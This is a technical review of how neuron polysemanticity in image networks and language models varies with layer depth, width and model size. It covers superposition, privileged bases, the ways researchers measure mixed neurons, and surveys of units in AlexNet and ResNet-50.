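# How neuron polysemanticity varies with layer depth, network width and model size

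## What a polysemantic neuron is, and why depth, width and size might matter

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The distinction comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal numbers. Neurons are a natural place to start because every network has a definite list of them, and anyone with the model can record when each one fires. An analyst could interpret the neurons on that list one by one if each had a single meaning, but the list is much less useful if many have several.

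The number of polysemantic neurons varies between networks and between layers of the same network. Researchers have looked at whether it varies with a layer's depth (its distance from the input), its width (how many neurons it has), and the size of the whole model.

### Neurons in image networks and language models

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list of numbers, and its activation is the number at that position. In a convolutional network, which is designed for images, a layer applies the same small filters at every place in the picture, so each filter produces a map of activations. This map, called a channel, counts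 as one neuron.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. In an MLP layer, one weight matrix turns the token's vector into a longer one, often four times as long. A nonlinearity then acts on each coordinate, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original length. The coordinates of the longer vector are the model's neurons.

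*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described clean and mixed neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains curve detectors. Each fires at curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. The evidence that these neurons detect curves is unusually thorough. Images optimised to excite such a neuron show curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour. The neurons might still respond to a second stimulus, but it would have to be rare or the response weak.

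Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of the same network, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which have no shape in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case in GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI language model, where a neuron reacts strongly to commas in lists but also to adjectives such as "small" and "tired" and to some prepositions. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

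A neuron that responds to varied stimuli is polysemantic only if those stimuli are unrelated. InceptionV1's neurons that fire for dog heads facing either left or right don't qualify, because they respond to one thing in two poses. Someone has to judge whether stimuli are related, and can get it wrong. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, concede that a cat's paw and the front of a car might share something people fail to see, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things. Methods of measuring polysemanticity deal with this problem in different ways.

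Polysemantic neurons become much harder to interpret when they connect to each other. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which an analyst cannot consider one at a time.

### Features and superposition

Neurons respond to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "text is French" or "curved edge". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They prefer the last but admit that it is slightly circular. The circularity is something of a problem for questions about model size,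 because the definition already assumes that features stop sharing neurons once a network has enough neurons.

Most of this literature treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move in that direction. A neuron is monosemantic when one feature's direction runs along the neuron's axis and no other feature contributes to the neuron's activation.

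A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a layer uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that mixed neurons then follow by the pigeonhole principle, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

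Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, which is the first minus the second. A positive value means the first is present, a negative value means the second is, and a ReLU can tell them apart. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel. If each occurs independently with probability *p*, that happens with probability *p*², and the expected squared error over the two features is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected error of *p*. At *p* = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing gives the lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and the ratio between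 the two errors grows as the features become rarer.

A larger network can resolve such ambiguities by combining neurons. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that fires only when both are active will respond only to cars. InceptionV1 seems to contain something similar. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one of its middle layers, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network already had a clean neuron for cars, so the mixture cannot be due to difficulty in telling cars from dogs. The researchers explain it as a way to save neurons, since the same ones are seldom needed for cars and dogs at once.

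Superposition is one cause of polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also exist without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a rotation. A layer with two coordinates could give features *a* and *b* one coordinate each, but it could also store (*a* − *b*)/√2 in the first and (*a* + *b*)/√2 in the second. Both coordinates would then respond to both features, but the two feature directions would still be perpendicular, so the features wouldn't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes back by 45° would recover *a* and *b* exactly. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast between rotated and overlapping directions in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show that even when a layer has ample neurons for every feature, random starting weights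 can tie two features to one neuron, and training then strengthens the tie. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The expected effect of width depends on why neurons are polysemantic. If the network has too few neurons for its features, adding neurons eases the shortage. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, adding neurons has no particular effect. If features share a neuron by accident, adding neurons makes this less likely but still possible.

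### Why features might line up with neurons at all

A layer can store its features along any set of directions, so the existence of clean neurons needs explaining. The usual explanation is the nonlinearity. In the rotated example, suppose that only *b* is present, with value 1, so the two coordinates hold −0.71 and 0.71. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and sets the first to zero. Turning the axes back then gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, instead of the original 0 and 1. If each feature had its own coordinate, the ReLU would have left both values unchanged.

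A function that acts on each coordinate separately makes the coordinate axes different from all other directions. A layer with such a function has a privileged basis, which creates pressure during training to align features with neurons. But the benefit of packing in extra features can outweigh the damage from misalignment. Elhage and colleagues describe the two pressures as countervailing forces.

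The residual stream of a transformer has no comparable pressure. It is a running sum, in which each token carries a vector, and every attention or MLP layer reads from that vector through a weight matrix and adds its output back. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). No nonlinearity acts on the sum coordinate by coordinate, so one could rotate everything the layers write into the stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. The numbers in the stream would change, but the model would behave identically. No coordinate should therefore mean more than any other direction, so researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for MLP layers and other places with a privileged basis. *Softmax Linear Units* predicts even stronger superposition in the residual stream than in the MLP layers.

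Real models depart from this somewhat. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that individual coordinates of the stream are special. The paper ruled out two obvious causes, layer normalization and the finite precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each parameter. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the mechanism with a thought experiment. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. So the training algorithm, as well as the architecture, can favour some axes over others.

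### Depth, width and size

Depth here means a layer's position between input and output. To compare models with different numbers of layers, it has to be expressed as a fraction of the total number of layers, because the twelfth layer may be the last in one model and a quarter of the way through another. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Size is the number of parameters in the whole model, nearly all of which are weights.

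Layers at different depths can be compared within a single network, but in some networks width also changes with depth. The MLP layers of a standard transformer all have the same width, while the later layers of a convolutional network usually have more channels. In InceptionV1, for example, the first of the nine composite layers has 256 channels and the last has 1,024. Comparing early and late layers in such a network therefore also means comparing narrow layers with wide ones.

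Width and size are harder to separate, because developers usually publish language models in families whose members differ in several ways at once. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes in 2019, is a typical family.

| GPT-2 model | Parameters | Layers | Neurons per MLP layer | MLP neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
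| Large | 774 million | 36 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows twelvefold, the number of layers fourfold, and the width only about twofold. The residual stream widens along with the MLP layers, so each neuron also takes a longer vector as input. Training often changes too. Meta, for example, trained the two smaller of its first four Llama models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger on 1.4 trillion. If the neurons of a large model are less polysemantic than those of its smaller sibling, the cause could be the wider layers, the additional layers across which computation can be spread, the longer training, or some combination. Isolating width requires networks that differ only in width, and in practice those are small.

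In a mixture-of-experts model, you can't tell from the parameter count alone how many neurons process a given token, because the model divides its neurons into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that this allows many times more neurons for a similar amount of computation, so they expect such models to have less superposition.

### What one would expect

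If neurons mix features mostly because there are too few neurons, adding neurons should reduce the mixing. A lower limit on the overlap between feature directions gives a rough sense of how much. When a layer of *m* neurons represents *d* features as directions of length 1, and *d* is larger than *m*, Shi and colleagues state that the total squared overlap between different directions is at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, or *d*/*m* − 1 per feature. With 4,000 features, the limit per feature is 3 for 1,000 neurons and 1 for 2,000 neurons. The formula measures interference between directions, not the number of mixed neurons, and it assumes that the layer keeps every feature at full strength.

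Depth should affect polysemanticity because layers differ in how rare their features are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A layer that must store many rare features should then contain more polysemantic neurons than one that stores a few common features. Elhage and colleagues cite two observations in support. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and later layers detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In transformer language models, the first MLP layer is often extremely polysemantic, and they suggest this may be because it distinguishes many readings of the same token, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch, each of which would be a rare feature.

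These reports describe experience and give no figures. They also point in opposite directions, since the late layers are the mixed ones in the image network and the first layer is the mixed one in language models. One principle can explain both patterns because nobody independently measured how rare the features were, and it could have explained the reverse about as easily. The opposite patterns do rule out a general law that mixing must rise, or fall, from input to output in every kind of network.

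The effect of size is the least certain of the three, because a larger model may also learn more features. In small trained networks, Scherlis and colleagues found that the most important features tend to get their own dimension, less important ones share, and the network ignores the least important. A wider layer can use the extra room to separate features that were sharing or to represent features that were left out. In the example above, 2,000 neurons lower the limit on overlap from 3 to 1 only if the number of features stays at 4,000. If the larger layer represents 8,000 features, the limit is 3 again. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with scale, involve a constant share of features, or increase. Even if a large model's neurons are as polysemantic as a small one's, the extra neurons may still reduce sharing among any fixed set of features,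 with new features taking up the room.

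## How researchers measure whether a neuron is mixed

Researchers judge indirectly whether a neuron is mixed, because counting its features would require a full list of the features in a real network, which no one has. For example, they check whether the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly look alike, how well a single label predicts its activations, or which words it makes a language model more likely to produce. These measures often give conflicting results for the same neuron. Some are also less accurate in early layers than in late ones, which is a problem for any comparison by depth.

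### Looking at the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through a network, collect the ten or twenty inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly, and ask people whether the inputs have something in common. If they do, the neuron counts as monosemantic.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron's top examples, the sentences that activate it most, can give the wrong idea of what it responds to. They gave BERT, a Google language model, about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the top examples from each collection separately. For neuron 221 of the last layer, the top examples from the question site Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from a Wikipedia dataset opened with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out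 of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one collection would have found a clear but misleading meaning, which the researchers call an interpretability illusion.

They then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random picks. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, so a shared pattern was no evidence that a neuron was less mixed than any other direction. This is probably because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentence in any direction has neighbours on the same topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the topic at the extreme differs between collections.

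The finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues may not fully apply to MLP neurons, because they studied coordinates of BERT's final output vector, which lacks the privileged basis of an MLP layer.

Top examples also cover very little of what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each neuron of ResNet-50, an image network, and measured how much this changed the network's performance on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. The top 100's share rose from 0.3% in the first layer to 2% in the last group of layers, so top examples are even less representative in early layers. Anthropic, which had people judge top examples in *Softmax Linear Units*, later doubted that metric.

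A neuron's weaker activations can have a different subject from its strongest ones. One late neuron in ResNet-50 fires strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar shifts in the hidden states of a small Llama model. On technology news, one coordinate activated moderately for articles about microchips, while its highest activations came on articles that included business topics such as subscription plans.

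A simplified, invented version of the skiing neuron shows how different measures score such a neuron. Suppose a test set has ten classes with 100 pictures each, and the neuron's activation is 10 on half of the skiing pictures, 2 on the other half, 4 on every dog picture and 0 on everything else. Its top 50 examples all show skiing, so human judges would call it clean.

### Class selectivity and labelled regions

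Class selectivity compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the selectivity formula from neuroscience. The result is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The invented neuron averages 6 on skiing, 4 on dogs and 0 on the other eight classes. Its average over the nine classes other than skiing is 0.44, which gives a selectivity of 0.86. The neuron again appears to respond to only one class, because the eight zeros lower the average that includes dogs. This effect grows with the number of classes. If a neuron responded equally to two classes out of a thousand and to nothing else, its selectivity would be 0.998.

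The measure can also give low scores to neurons that respond to a single feature. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. A perfect curve detector would too, since curves appear in pictures of almost everything. Low selectivity in an early layer may therefore mean only that its features are simpler than the classes.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 pictures showed Monarch butterflies. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures in the test set did not activate it at all. The researchers concluded that the neuron responds to an unknown feature that is common in pictures of Monarchs. That could still be a single feature, so a poor match with a class does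 not prove that a neuron is mixed. In the next layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 pictures from one class.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled regions of pictures instead of classes. The researchers assembled a dataset with labels for over a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the picture, marked the area above the threshold, and compared it with each label's area. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is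 above 0.04.

That bar is low partly because the marked area is so small. If we treat each picture as a single region, the top 0.5% for the invented neuron is five pictures, all of skiing. The IoU with "skiing" is 5/100, or 0.05, so the neuron counts as a skiing detector. The dog pictures never reach the threshold. Even if they did, Bau and colleagues keep only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron that detects two things counts as a detector of only one.

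Neurons also score badly if the dataset lacks a label for what they detect, which happens more in early layers. When Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for AlexNet neurons that humans could interpret, the raters accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. If a study finds more detectors in deeper layers, some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of labels.

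### Probes with a single neuron

A sparse probe is a classifier that uses only a few neurons to predict whether a feature is present. With one neuron, it amounts to a threshold on that neuron's activation. Its precision *P* is the share of examples above the threshold that have the feature, and its recall *R* is the share of examples with the feature that are above the threshold. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) combine the two as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

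The invented neuron does worse here. With a threshold between 4 and 10, every picture above it shows skiing, but half of the skiing pictures fall below, so the F1 is 0.67. With a threshold just above 0, the probe selects all the skiing pictures and all the dogs, and the F1 is also 0.67. No other threshold does better. But if all skiing pictures had an activation of 10, a threshold of 5 would give a perfect F1, which would not show that the neuron also responds to dogs.

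The score also depends on which examples that lack the feature are in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted its activations in ordinary text, fewer than half were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are rare in a random sample of text, so they had hardly affected the score.

### Simulating a neuron from a written explanation

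*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the judgement. GPT-4 reads text excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The neuron's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

The weakness is that half the excerpts are top examples and half are random. Suppose the explanation for the invented neuron is "skiing", and the simulation predicts 1 for skiing pictures and 0 for all others. The correlation is 0.69 over all 1,000 pictures, but 1 over five top pictures and five random ones that don't activate the neuron. If one of the random pictures shows a dog, the correlation is still 0.97.

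Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences to fit each explanation and searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the explanations. They give the example of a neuron that fires only for "2000" but is explained as "2000 and 2001". This wrong explanation can still score highly because a handful of random excerpts will almost never contain "2001".

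Low scores are also hard to interpret. A low-scoring neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent a single concept that people have no word for, as OpenAI's post of the same name points out. Some neurons also scored badly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did.

### Output weights

One can also judge a language model's neuron by its effect on the output. The unembedding matrix turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the neuron's output weights gives one number *w* per token, which is how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. Excess kurtosis then measures how far a few extreme values dominate the list:

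excess kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean of the numbers and σ their standard deviation. A normal distribution scores 0, and a neuron that strongly affects only a few tokens scores high.

If a neuron raises 100 out of 50,000 tokens equally and leaves the others alone, its excess kurtosis is about 495, whether all 100 tokens concern skiing or 50 concern skiing and 50 concern dogs. A neuron with one simple function can also score low. If it raises half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount, its excess kurtosis is −2. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons somewhat like this, which fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, raise most capitalised tokens and lower most lower-case ones. The measure also excludes a neuron's effects through later layers, so it probably suits neurons in late layers better than those in early ones.

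### How broad a feature can be

A neuron that fires for every mammal is monosemantic if "mammal" is one feature, but polysemantic if "dog", "whale" and "bat" are separate features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example in which a neuron is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires for the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" has 0.67 and "animal" has 0.5. A researcher who didn't have the label "pet" might conclude that the neuron mixes dogs and cats. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that make the neuron fire could not tell whether "pet" or "animal" was the better label, since both fit all three.

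They turned this into two tests for measures of how well a label fits a neuron. The score should fall if the label becomes too narrow or too broad. Only 5 of the 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU, F1 and ordinary correlation. Scoring a label on top examples alone failed at least one test, as did correlation on a mixture of top and random examples, the measure Bills and colleagues had used.

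Passing these tests doesn't show that researchers chose the right features. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe with high recall and low precision may have found either a polysemantic neuron or a neuron that represents a single feature broader than the label. They also warn that larger models may use more specific features. If so, a fixed set of labels could fit a small model better than a large one and make the large model's neurons look worse.

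In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues measure how mixed a neuron is. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of its activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model describe each cluster. The score is the average similarity of the five descriptions, so a low score indicates a mixed neuron. By this measure, a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responds to very diverse text. Seven people's ratings largely agreed with the scores, but they judged only eight cases. The method misses weak activations because it samples only the top 1%, which for the invented neuron would be ten pictures of skiing.

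### Words with several meanings

A neuron that fires for "bank" in the sense of a lender and in the sense of a riverside seems to mix two unrelated features. But it may simply detect the word "bank", which is one feature. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated how much apparent mixing comes from shared words. They compared pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
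|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in both | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

Researchers used 407 nouns and verbs, in sentences where human annotators had marked each word's meaning. For each pair of sentences, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the chosen word and calculated how similar the two sets were. In all nine models they tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively.

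To compare layers, they divided this difference by the full range of overlap, from pairs that share both word and meaning to pairs that share neither. A ratio above 0 means that a shared word adds more overlap than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Other models mostly showed a similar decline, but in ELECTRA, a small model that reads whole sentences at once, the ratio rose again near the last layer. Shared words therefore exaggerate mixing most in early layers.

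Some of this overlap may be unavoidable. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "bank" in "the bank of the river", it can't yet use "river" to determine which meaning applies.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons that distinguish the meanings of a word. They took the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two meanings, divided it by the standard deviation, and called the neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2. In BERT, ELECTRA and the two smallest GPT-2 models, fewer than 1% of neurons qualified in any layer. The highest share they report is 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B. This threshold is strict, since statisticians usually call 0.8 a large effect, but lowering it to 1.5 only about doubled the shares. Still, disabling these few neurons in GPT-2 cut its accuracy at telling meanings apart by 8 percentage points, from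 73%, while disabling neurons that don't distinguish meanings cut it by less than 1.

Shared words account for only part of the mixing, however. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to allow for neurons that detect specific words, about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons originally classed as polysemantic no longer were. They consider this a lower bound because they adjusted only for the 50 clearest detectors of each word.

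The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to separate mixed features by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active units from a much larger set. In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the units that were active for an ambiguous word failed to distinguish its meanings. Quadrupling the number of units made little difference. One unit failed to distinguish the meanings of 232 different words and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form, but a unit that fires for "foot", "church" and "kick" cannot be detecting a single word. A unit that fails to distinguish a word's meanings may therefore be either a clean detector for that word or thoroughly mixed.

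## Surveys of units in vision networks, by layer and by model

In image networks, people can name what a neuron responds to more often in late layers than in early ones. Late neurons may still be just as polysemantic, since a neuron can match a name and also respond to something else. The only survey here that tried to score polysemanticity directly found more of it in a late layer than in the layer before. Larger networks contain more neurons that match nameable concepts, but they also have more neurons overall, and people are no better at predicting how an individual neuron behaves in large networks than in small ones.

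### From colours to objects

Bau and colleagues surveyed the five convolutional layers of AlexNet after training it on pictures of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. To check their automatic labels, they used descriptions written by people. Three raters had looked at the picture patches that activated a neuron most strongly, and each had written a short phrase. Other raters then judged whether the best phrase was valid, and if it was, the neuron counted as interpretable. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, give the counts by type:

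| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

From the first layer to the fifth, what the interpretable neurons detect changes much more than the share of neurons people can interpret. Colour detectors fall from 63% of the interpretable neurons to 6%, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. The share of neurons people can interpret also rises, apart from a dip in the second layer. Width can't explain all of that rise, because the second and fifth layers both have 256 neurons but their shares differ by 27 percentage points.

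Some of the rise probably occurs because simple patterns are hard to put into words. When another group of raters checked the human descriptions, they accepted 82% in the first layer, 76% in the second and 91% in the fifth. For texture detectors, they accepted 68% in the first layer and 96% in the fifth. An early neuron that responds to a single pattern may therefore count as uninterpretable because nobody can describe the pattern well. A neuron that responds to several patterns may also count as interpretable, because the raters saw only the patches that activated it most strongly.

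The automatic labels show the same progression. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and more objects and parts appear in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the later layers of three deeper networks, VGG16, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and ResNet-152.

Two choices in the method affect how large this change looks. The first is the main score, which counts the different concepts that a layer's neurons match. The dataset has 584 object labels and 468 scene labels but only 47 textures and 11 colours, so 36 colour detectors can add at most 11 to a layer's score, while 36 object detectors could add 36. The second is the strict activation threshold. With a looser one, more neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer match colours and textures. Zhou and colleagues show two neurons that match paintings and horses at the usual threshold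 but match "brown" best at a looser one, so neither responds only to the object in its label.

Keeping only the best label for each neuron hides the other things it responds to. In layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, neuron 225 fires for horses and dogs, and neuron 759 fires for white ellipsoids and jets. Zhou and colleagues describe such neurons as detecting generalisations of a concept. That seems reasonable for horses and dogs, and perhaps for jets if the neuron detects smooth white shapes, but the score does not distinguish these neurons from neurons with one narrow meaning.

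The type of detector a unit becomes depends on the training task as well as the layer. Versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, on tasks such as predicting the order of video frames, had many texture detectors in the fifth layer but relatively few object detectors. A version trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Object detectors in late layers are thus typical of networks trained to classify objects or scenes, and the trend with depth may differ in networks trained for other tasks.

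Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons match concepts better than other directions in the layer do. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the fifth layer, making each new coordinate a mixture of the old ones, the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. The rotation removes no information, and when Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it, the network classified 51.7% of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation. The drop in matched concepts contrasts with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding for the final output of BERT, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. It fits the idea that a nonlinearity acting on each coordinate pushes features towards individual neurons, at least in a late layer of AlexNet. A test on one layer can't show whether this effect strengthens or weakens with depth.

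### Class selectivity by layer

Class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the other classes, also rises with depth. Morcos and colleagues found this in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Both networks get wider with depth, the smaller one going from 64 neurons per layer to 512, so the trend could reflect width as well as depth.

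A simpler explanation is that class information is easier to read from later layers. Morcos and colleagues point out that Alain and Bengio found this in 2016, using linear classifiers that read all of a layer's neurons at once. If a layer as a whole separates the classes better, its neurons will tend to be more selective on average, even if they respond to several classes.

Selectivity also seems to be less useful in early layers. Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective neurons tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.43). This relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones.

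Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead added a term to the training objective that penalises class selectivity. In some experiments, they applied it only to the first three or the last three layers. In ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity in the first three layers improved accuracy. Penalising it in the last three improved accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and only when the penalty was weak. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty had little or no effect on accuracy when applied to the first three layers, but reduced it when applied to the last three. They conclude that class selectivity is less necessary in early layers, or more harmful there.

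They also checked whether the penalty had moved selectivity from individual neurons to combinations of them. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of its neurons with the highest class selectivity. In the final two convolutional layers, this maximum hardly changed, however strong the penalty. Layers near the output apparently keep class information in some set of directions even when training discourages selectivity in individual neurons. The output layer has one neuron per class, so selectivity may rise with depth partly because later layers are closer to it.

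### A polysemanticity index for ResNet-50

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure directly whether a neuron has several meanings. They studied the last two of the four groups of layers in ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly and converted them into vectors with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures with similar content. The researchers then sorted the 50 vectors into between two and five clusters and calculated three scores:

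- *S* measures how well separated the clusters are. It is the average silhouette coefficient, which compares a patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.
- *Q* measures how closely the clusters correspond to the class labels of the pictures.
- *D* measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the gap in similarity between the best and the second-best of 1,602 text descriptions, averaged over the clusters.

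Random data would also produce scores above zero, so each score needs a baseline. For *Q*, the researchers shuffled the cluster assignments 20 times and recalculated the score. For *D*, they used unrelated or shuffled texts, and for *S*, they rotated the vectors at random. They expressed each real score as *z*, the number of standard deviations above its baseline average, and converted it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The polysemanticity index is the product of the three results. A neuron at the baseline average on all three scores gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one two standard deviations above it on all three gets about 0.88³, or 0.68.

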